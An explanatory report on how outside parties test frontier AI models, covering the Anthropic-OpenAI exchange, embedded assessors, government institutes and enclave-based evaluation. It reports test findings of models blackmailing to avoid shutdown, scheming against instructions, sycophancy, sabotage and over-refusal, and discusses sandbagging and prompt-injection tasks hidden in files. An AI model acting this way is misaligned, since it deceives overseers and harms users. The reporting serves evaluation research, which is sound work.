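OpenAI's first group of tests checked whether a model follows its standing instructions when a user's requests conflict with them. In one test, the instructions contained a password and the test messages were designed to extract it. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. In another, simulated users pressed a model over several turns to break an instruction, and the Claude models did slightly better than o3. Some of the failures to follow instructions were good behaviour. For example, every model told to speak only in poems switched to prose when a user described a life-threatening emergency.

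The second group consisted of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's training against harmful answers. OpenAI asked 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations. The Claude models scored a little below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read the answers and concluded that the automatic grader's mistakes caused most of the gap. In one case, a landlord asked how to disguise discrimination against tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4's flat refusal but failed Opus 4 for advising the landlord to apply lawful criteria equally.

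On factual questions without web search, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models nearly always answered, so they gave more right answers and more invented ones. The ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the Claude models. If that ratio were one to one, a model that refused 70 of 100 questions would get 15 right and 15 wrong, while a model that answered all 100 would get 50 right and 50 wrong. The better approach depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

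The last group of tests looked for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its instructions or lies about what it has done. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that specialises in this problem, had built 13 scenarios. In one, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a powerful tool and is then tempted to use it. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, Opus 4 and o4-mini schemed more, and the two companies' models hardly differed overall.

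A model that schemed every time in one scenario and never in the other 12 would average 7.7%, the same as one that schemed 7.7% of the time in all of them. OpenAI therefore also counted the scenarios in which each model's scheming rate was zero, below 5% and below 50%. Observing no scheming in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic relied heavily on automated agents. Agents built on Claude generated thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and another agent ran 50 longer investigations per model, each lasting about 100 turns. Staff also built fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak documents.

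*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, says that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 in most respects. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users make drugs or biological weapons or plan terrorist attacks, and often needed little more than a direct request. Every model tried blackmail to avoid being shut down when it had a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. All of them were also sometimes sycophantic, even endorsing users' delusions, and Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often.

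o3's caution also led it to refuse inappropriately in about 4% of the extreme cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In a test of subtle sabotage, the Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's, but mostly because they were better at long tasks in general. Anthropic was "not acutely concerned" about high-stakes sabotage by any of the models, but it was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3.

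### What the exchange could show

A rival can bring tests that a model's developer would not have thought of. OpenAI found Anthropic's scenarios on whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour useful for this reason. It also acknowledged that the weaknesses Anthropic found, including cooperation with misuse, largely matched problems it was already working on.

The most credible results went against the tester's interest. Anthropic reported that an OpenAI model was better aligned than its own Opus 4, although Anthropic's test format probably put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Anthropic also used Claude models to summarise and score much of the output, which could have introduced another bias.

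OpenAI's tests tended to make its own models look worse. Its staff had developed the prompts with conflicting instructions and most of the scheming scenarios by searching for weaknesses in OpenAI's models. They then gave the same material to Claude. CASP is biased against AlphaFold 3 in the same way, because it prefers proteins that AlphaFold 3 gets wrong. The Claude models' slight lead over o3 on conflicting instructions is therefore weak evidence that they were better, and OpenAI said the result was to be expected.

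Neither company could test its rival's models quite as it tests its own. OpenAI's models accept a separate layer of instructions from an app's developer. Claude lacked this layer, so OpenAI left it out. This mattered in a test where the model played a mathematics tutor who must not give away the answer. With the layer included, o3 scored above 0.98, and GPT-4.1 rose from a much lower score to above 0.75. Some of Anthropic's tests write the start of the model's reply, which OpenAI's API does not let outsiders do. OpenAI warned that the two companies were not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons."

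The testers also saw only text, and neither side could inspect the other's weights, training data or records of how staff used the models internally. OpenAI could read Claude's written reasoning, but found Opus 4 harder to interpret than o3 because Opus 4 tended to avoid the language of deception even while misleading someone. Some of the reasoning showed that models suspected they were being tested, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret.

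Using an API also meant sending in-house test questions to a competitor's computers. Without a coordinator, each company decided which tests to run, how to grade them and what to publish, so readers cannot tell whether either left anything out. The results came too late to affect any release, since the models were already on the market and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the reports appeared.

### Reactions, and no second exchange

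Some press coverage was alarming, such as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*, which described a "troubling picture" of how the models behaved with their guardrails loosened. That was a fair account of the misuse results, but both companies had warned that their scenarios were artificial and did not show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* described the timing as intriguing. Earlier in August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. Both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the tests, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The dispute still showed that a company can lose the access it needs for testing because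 of a commercial quarrel with the model's owner.

The two companies do not seem to have repeated the exchange or brought in other developers. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, which lists its research up to July 2026, includes no second round, and neither company appears to have announced one since. Testing without an agreement continued. In October 2025 Anthropic published a study that used more than 300,000 queries to test models from four developers, including OpenAI. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models from several companies sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Such studies do not require a rival's cooperation, but they also give the rival no reason to relax its safeguards for testing.

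In February and March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies did not have to show these models to one another.

### Assessors inside the companies

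The next step was to bring assessors into the companies' offices. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late, because a model may cause harm while staff use it internally, long before release. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine through an API. Apollo cites a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident arose much earlier in development than the final tests.

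In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same. A month later, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets.

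Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR staff received company laptops, desks and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

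A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a defined task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes terms for the others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Scope | Publication |
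|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with employee-like access | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a planned test of its monitoring | Independent, subject to OpenAI's redactions and requests for delay |
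| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

OpenAI's terms are stricter than Anthropic's. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, whereas Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication. It also decides on each request from Transluce for more access, although Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

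The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. Transluce will be able to examine at least one such model, but its public report can cover only released models, as the 2025 exchange did. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the company's management will see the unpublished results.

### A first report, mostly redacted

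Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's early work at Anthropic, an assessment that lasted from 12 August to 29 October. METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

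METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR also compared the company's public and private statements, which it could not have done by testing models through an API. Anthropic had said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

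According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers had to take much of this on trust. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. The work had begun two months before that announcement, so an earlier agreement may have applied. METR published the report a week after the work ended, so the redactions did not delay it for long.

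### Are the assessors independent?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. The last point is the strongest, because a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor, so Amodei's comparison with bank supervision claims too much. But METR published an unflattering comparison of Anthropic's public and private statements, and it disclosed how much Anthropic had removed.

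Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's four choices are good but the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than assessment. His criticism of Goodfire's role seems right, because the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers.

Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Embedded assessments are hard to repeat, since another group would need the same access, and they do not produce scores that customers could compare. METR now works at both companies and could in principle study the same questions at each, but so far it has studied the pace of research at Anthropic and plans to study a single training run at OpenAI. Transluce and OpenAI intend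 to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

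## National AI institutes test frontier models

METR and the other assessors work inside AI companies at the companies' invitation. Several governments have institutes that test frontier models, the most capable models of the day. Companies mostly cooperate with these institutes voluntarily too, but a government can draw on secret information about threats and use the law to hold back a model it considers dangerous.

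The institutes have worked together since November 2024, when nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, which chaired the network (NIST fact sheet, 2024). After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

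### Three institutes, one model, different scores

In October and November 2024, the AI Safety Institutes (AISIs) of the US, the UK and Singapore each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with public weights. They chose old public tests that strong models had nearly mastered, to compare their methods rather than learn anything new about the model. The tests included GSM8K, which covers school arithmetic, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results.

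| Institute | GSM8K, accuracy | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | Instructions for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% | Basic, with four examples |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3% | Basic, with no examples |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7% | Detailed, with reasoning before the answer |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and let it reason in writing. Singapore and the US used the same examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams read one another's code and transcripts and traced the differences to limits on answer length and to how their software picked out the final number. A length limit had also distorted the first version of Scale AI's GSM1k results.

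The US team deliberately created the gap on SQuAD 2.0 by spending extra time improving its instructions, and its score was 9.4 points above the UK's. None of the three scores is wrong, but the differences would matter a great deal if governments used such a test to make decisions. If the rule were to restrict every model that scored above 80%, the US would have restricted this model, while Singapore and the UK would have allowed it, although all three tested the same weights.

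The US institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English. The network concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

### Ten languages, and then agents

The network followed this up in February 2025 with an exercise in ten languages, without the US. Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on requests involving crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to get round a model's safeguards (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The other institutes helped to translate more than 6,000 prompts and judged the answers in languages their staff spoke. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, on slightly different computing set-ups,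 to find out how much this affected the results.

The report calls the models A and B without revealing which is which. Human judges found 85.1% of A's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of B's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but on privacy English scored about 8 points below the best other language for A and about 14 points below it for B.

A third language model also judged the answers. It disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones, most often because it accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. The test could also mislead people. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping would have been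 legal there.

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls it the network's largest so far. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Singapore led one half, on fraud and leaks of private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something criminal. In others, the request was harmless, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools were simulated.

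One agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%. These rates are hard to interpret because an agent could fail either by doing harm or by being unable to do a harmless task. The Canadian team found that hidden instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English, and suspected that the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi. If so, the agents will become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

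The UK led the other half of the exercise, on hacking. The UK and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office first ran two open-weight models with identical settings on 119 practice problems, giving each model ten attempts per problem. Each institute then changed particular settings, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference. Doubling the amount of text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, hardly helped. Making the choice of words more random made one model perform worse, but the report is inconsistent about which one. It is Model E in the statistical analysis and Model F in the conclusions.

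Faults in the test may have lowered the models' scores more. On the larger set of problems, a search of the records found signs of missing or incorrect files in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The models could still have solved the problems in other ways, so these faults do not explain every failure, but the scores probably understate the models' abilities.

### The guidance of July 2026

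The network put some of these lessons into its first good-practice guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), completed around the time of a July meeting in Seoul. The guide is for outside testers who use existing tests with automatic grading. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people do something harmful, so it covers only a small part of what governments need to know before a release.

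According to the guide, testers should grade every model's answers the same way, but may adapt the instructions to each model if they want to find out what it can do. They should not develop those instructions on the questions used for the final score. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning the instructions and 20–30% for the score, with a handful more for early experiments.

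This prevents testers from fitting their instructions to the final questions, but it makes the score less precise when questions are scarce. If a model gets half of 100 questions right, its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If only 25 questions remain for the final test, the standard error rises to 10 points. The network says the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and that a tester with a very large set needs a smaller share for tuning.

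The guide also tells testers to keep full records, including the model's version, its settings and the company that ran it. Testers should compare early results with published scores and investigate large gaps, in case a service is running the model badly. They should check the grading model against human judges, and read transcripts for cheating, refusals and signs that a model has detected that it is being tested.

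### Testing before release

Joint exercises with public questions are mainly for improving methods. Institutes do more sensitive work when they test models that are not yet on sale.

The British institute, which changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, described its approach in UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its main concerns were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, agents that escape human oversight, and harm to individuals and society. It planned three levels of testing:

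1. Automatic tests, which take a few days to run and one or two weeks to check and report.
2. Tests with more work by hand, including attempts by experts to misuse the model, which take one or two weeks.
3. In-depth testing by specialists, sometimes with studies of whether people do better with the model than without it, which can take several weeks.

A worrying result at one level of testing leads to the next level. The institute said at the time that the science was not yet developed enough for it to certify any system as safe.

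The US institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. That autumn, the American and British institutes both tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes a description of this work as "separate but complementary tests". NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that the two institutes then tested o1 together during a limited period before its release that December.

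The US institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST but separate from the AITE programme. It has renegotiated the two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. These allow testing before and after release, and developers may provide versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Such versions are useful because a model's refusal to answer a question about weapons doesn't show whether it could answer.

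The government has not published the details of these agreements. If CAISI has only query access, as most outside testers do, the developer could read the government's questions unless the two sides made special arrangements. Singapore tried to solve this problem by running its test inside a secure enclave.

### Why a government can hold these questions

CAISI can call on a task force named Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). It brings together experts from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. Its subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks and conventional military uses. NIST announced TRAINS in November 2024, although *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* described it as new in May 2026.

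To test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, testers need to know which steps are hard and who might attempt them. UK AISI says working this out often requires highly sensitive information about routes to harm and the people who pose a threat. Governments collect this information through their intelligence services and weapons laboratories. They can show it to security-cleared staff in secure buildings and prosecute anyone who leaks it. Most university groups have no right to receive it, and academics usually want to publish their work.

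There are exceptions. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University runs the Software Engineering Institute. Both are federally funded centres that work for the Defense Department and have secure facilities. The deciding factors are therefore clearance and secure premises, not whether the testers work for a university.

### The American framework of 2026

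On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up secret government tests of AI models' hacking abilities. Mingyan Liu explains the procedure in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A model that crosses a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", which are organisations that receive it early, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Taking part is voluntary.

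Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The executive order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but a developer that has seen a rival forced to withdraw its best models for almost three weeks has a strong reason to volunteer for testing.

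The White House finished the detailed framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The framework covers only cyberattacks, while CAISI tests models for biological and chemical weapons risks under its own agreements. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had not yet published the framework.

### When developers prefer a low score

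Companies enter CASP or First Proof hoping for a high score, but they may prefer a low score in a test of dangerous abilities. Under the US framework, a model that scores below the threshold avoids the label and the 30 days of government access that come with it.

Developers sometimes want to show that their models have dangerous abilities, because those abilities can also be useful. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems, and gave 50 organisations access so they could fix their software. The announcement advertised the model's abilities but also drew the government's attention. The White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more organisations access, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

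A high score on hard questions that a model has never seen is good evidence of ability, because the model cannot easily fake success. But a model can easily fail on purpose, and it can also fail by accident, for instance if it refuses to answer, misunderstands the instructions or runs into a fault in the test. A low score is therefore much weaker evidence that the ability is missing.

Developers could also use the usual forms of cheating to lower a score. A developer who had seen the questions could train a model to fail them, so the test still has to stay secret. A developer with ten versions of a model could submit the one that scored lowest. In 2024 UK AISI said that someone might manipulate AI systems to fail particular tests, but it described this as a future concern, not something it had seen.

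Testers respond mainly by trying hard to make the model succeed, which they call capability elicitation. They reword instructions, provide tools and more computing time, train the model further on similar tasks, and ask for a version without safeguards. They also give the model several attempts. If it succeeds with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

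1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A criminal who can keep trying may need only one success, so the average score can understate the danger. In the network's hacking exercise, one model solved 45 of 79 problems on some attempts but not on others.

Testers also compare a model's score with those of similar models and with the developer's own results, and look for an explanation if the score is surprisingly low. They read the transcripts for signs that the model recognised the test, but NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and there is not yet a good way to measure this.

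Taking a model through the British institute's three levels of testing one after another could take longer than the 30 days that the US framework allows. The American testers may work faster or run several kinds of test at once, but a short deadline makes them more likely to miss one of the model's abilities.

### Britain loses early access

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The British institute has usually tested such models before release, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had reportedly asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, attributes this to the news site Politico, which quoted a senior US official as saying "they're American companies". The official also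 said the US had followed the same policy with every new frontier model.

The administration seems to have changed its mind within weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, cited a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give the British institute early access. Neither the White House nor the companies had confirmed this when Reuters published.

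A government can reasonably want to be the first to learn about a dangerous ability in a model developed in its country, particularly one that could be used against its own networks. But if it asks companies to keep the model from an ally's testers, it also loses a check on its own testing. In the first joint exercise, Singapore's mistake was discovered because two other institutes had run the same test. The British institute can still buy access once a model is on sale, but by then the public has access too, and that version has its safeguards on.

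The dispute also showed that the institutes have little control over their access to models. Britain had no power to demand the models, and the companies were caught between two governments. In February, NIST (2026) had said CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" within the international network.

### How much should stay secret

The threshold in such a test is sensitive, as are the questions, because a developer who knew the exact threshold could aim to score just below it. But if the government publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it applies the test fairly.

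Liu criticises the American framework for letting the director of the NSA both set the standard and make the final decision on which models meet it. Nobody outside the NSA has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. Liu would keep the tests classified but have federally funded research centres, including the two run by MIT and Carnegie Mellon, assess the tests. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which are not currently public. The centres take no money from AI developers and already have the staff and secure buildings. However, they depend on money from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

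The Canadian institute has proposed a more general rule in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* Testers would explain a test's purpose and methods but withhold hazardous questions and successful ways around a model's safeguards. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls this "selective disclosure". NIST already does something similar with DNA screening software. It publishes the pass marks but changes the sequences every month. The US could at least publish who decides, how a developer can appeal, and how many models it has tested, none of which would help an attacker.

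*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* argues instead that the market should develop standard tests, because compulsory government tests would slow American companies down and could help large ones use regulation against open-source competitors. Private testers can measure general abilities well enough, but they cannot base their questions on classified intelligence. The worry about competition is more serious, and secrecy makes it worse, because a small developer that does not know the rules cannot prepare for them or show that the government treated a larger rival more leniently.

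## Double-blind evaluation inside a secure enclave

In 2026 two outside testers put private questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, on a machine that was meant to hide the model from the testers and the questions from Google. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced the tests on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), and the technical paper by Trask and colleagues gives the most detail. "Double-blind" here means that neither side sees the other's material, which is the mutual privacy that Bucknall and colleagues called for. In a medical trial, the term means that neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the real drug.

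The two testers were Singapore's AI safety institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that wants outsiders to audit the leading AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, supplied PySyft, the program the two sides used to exchange and approve code.

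### AILuminate and its reserve questions

AVERI took its questions from AILuminate, an MLCommons test that measures how often a chatbot gives harmful replies. Version 1.0 has 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, weapons of mass destruction, hate, defamation and bad advice on health or law.

MLCommons tests a system by sending it prompts and recording the replies. A group of other AI models then decides which replies break the guidelines, as MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains. Each trial is one prompt and one reply, so the test cannot catch harm that develops over a long conversation. According to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), the grades are relative to a set of reference models. A system can therefore get a good grade even if its rate of harmful replies is unacceptable. MLCommons warns that a system can do well and still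 be unsafe. Experts wrote the prompts to be clear-cut, but real users are often less clear.

MLCommons runs its AILuminate test privately and holds back some prompts to replace those in use. MLCommons' *Continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) cites BenchRisk, a method of rating AI tests, on which AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity, compared with a median of 5 for 26 tests. AVERI used reserve prompts that no model had ever processed. Sending them through Google's ordinary API would have exposed them on first use.

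### Encrypted memory and keys in the chip

Encryption usually protects data stored on a disk or sent across a network. To work on the data, a computer has to decrypt them, and whoever runs the computer can then read them from its memory. A secure enclave prevents this. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes it as a protected part of the processor and memory, isolated from the rest of the machine, where a program can work on unencrypted data.

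The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave also encrypts anything it writes to disk. A cloud company that inspected the memory or the disk should therefore find only unreadable data.

The chip has a second, permanent kind of key. During production, the manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, which it uses to sign statements, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each public key so that users can distinguish a genuine chip from software that imitates one. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses for certificates, a signature no longer proves that a statement came from a genuine chip.

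### Attestation and reproducible builds

Encrypted memory does not stop a cloud company from running a different program from the one its customer asked for and returning false results. A program inside an enclave could also copy the customer's data and send it out, so the customer needs to know exactly which software is running.

As the machine starts, each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application, records a digital fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs these fingerprints in a report called an attestation. The customer supplies a random number that the report must include, so that the operator cannot present an old report from before a software change. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The customer uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that leads to that enclave and not to another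 machine.

A fingerprint shows only that two files match. Reproducible builds also let customers check what the software does. The developers publish their source code and make sure that anyone who compiles it gets the same file, bit for bit. A customer can then read the code, compile it and compare the resulting file's fingerprint with the one in the report. Customers who lack the time or skill can rely on others to do this, because one honest person who finds and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

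The operating system also has to be more restricted than usual. If it allowed remote logins, an administrator could alter the program after the chip had signed the report. Enclaves therefore run modified systems with no keyboard, screen or remote login, and with tight limits on what programs can send out.

Nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild the lowest layers, which include the processor's built-in code. Trask and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since users already have to trust the manufacturer's signature. They add that these layers are the same for every customer, so an operator cannot change them to spy on one victim.

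### From two millionaires to a hidden model

These measures protect one customer from a cloud company, but an evaluation has two customers, each with something to hide from the other. Trask and colleagues explain the solution with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave running a short public program that accepts two balances, outputs who is richer, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program, check the attestation and send in their balances.

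Even this program reveals a little, because the poorer millionaire learns that the other has more than a certain amount. Someone who could rerun it with invented balances would learn much more. Each run could halve the possible range, so 30 comparisons would locate a fortune of up to $1 billion to within a dollar. A tester who could choose any output could have the enclave output the model's weights. The two sides therefore have to agree on what the program calculates, what it releases and how often it runs.

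The millionaires can read the whole program, but the two sides in an evaluation may not want to show each other all their code. The code that runs a commercial model contains trade secrets, and a tester may want to hide how it scores the answers. If either side hides some of its code, the other cannot safely approve that code.

The proposed solution relies on even secret code being made of ordinary steps, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. These steps come from public software libraries such as PyTorch and reveal nothing about a particular model. The owner may therefore black out secret passages if they use only operations on an agreed list. A tool called syft-restrict checks this, and would accept a hidden passage that multiplies two tables but reject one that opens a network connection. The tester does not learn how the model works, but can be fairly confident that the hidden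 code cannot send the questions to its owner.

Even with the list of permitted operations, the results still need to be limited. If a tester's hidden scoring code could reach the weights, it could conceal pieces of them in the decimal places of a score. A percentage rounded to a whole number has only 101 possible values, so it could carry very little information.

### One evaluation from agreement to result

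PySyft takes the two sides through these steps:

1. The model's owner prepares the weights and the code that runs them. The tester prepares the questions and the testing code.
2. One side rents an enclave from a cloud company and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock version of its property, with the right format but invented contents, for the other to work with.
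5. Both sides upload their real property and code over encrypted connections, with any secret passages blacked out.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and the automatic check of the hidden passages. Nothing runs until both have approved.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side the two have agreed on, or to both.

The enclave then shuts down and loses its memory key. This method resembles model submission in earlier programmes, but without a coordinator who could copy the model.

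### The tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

AVERI went first, with prompts covering chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers who wrote the prompts for MLCommons had signed non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons had not shared them widely even within its own working groups. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the replies, which its staff then judged. AILuminate normally uses AI models as judges, so a score from this test might not be comparable with the published grades.

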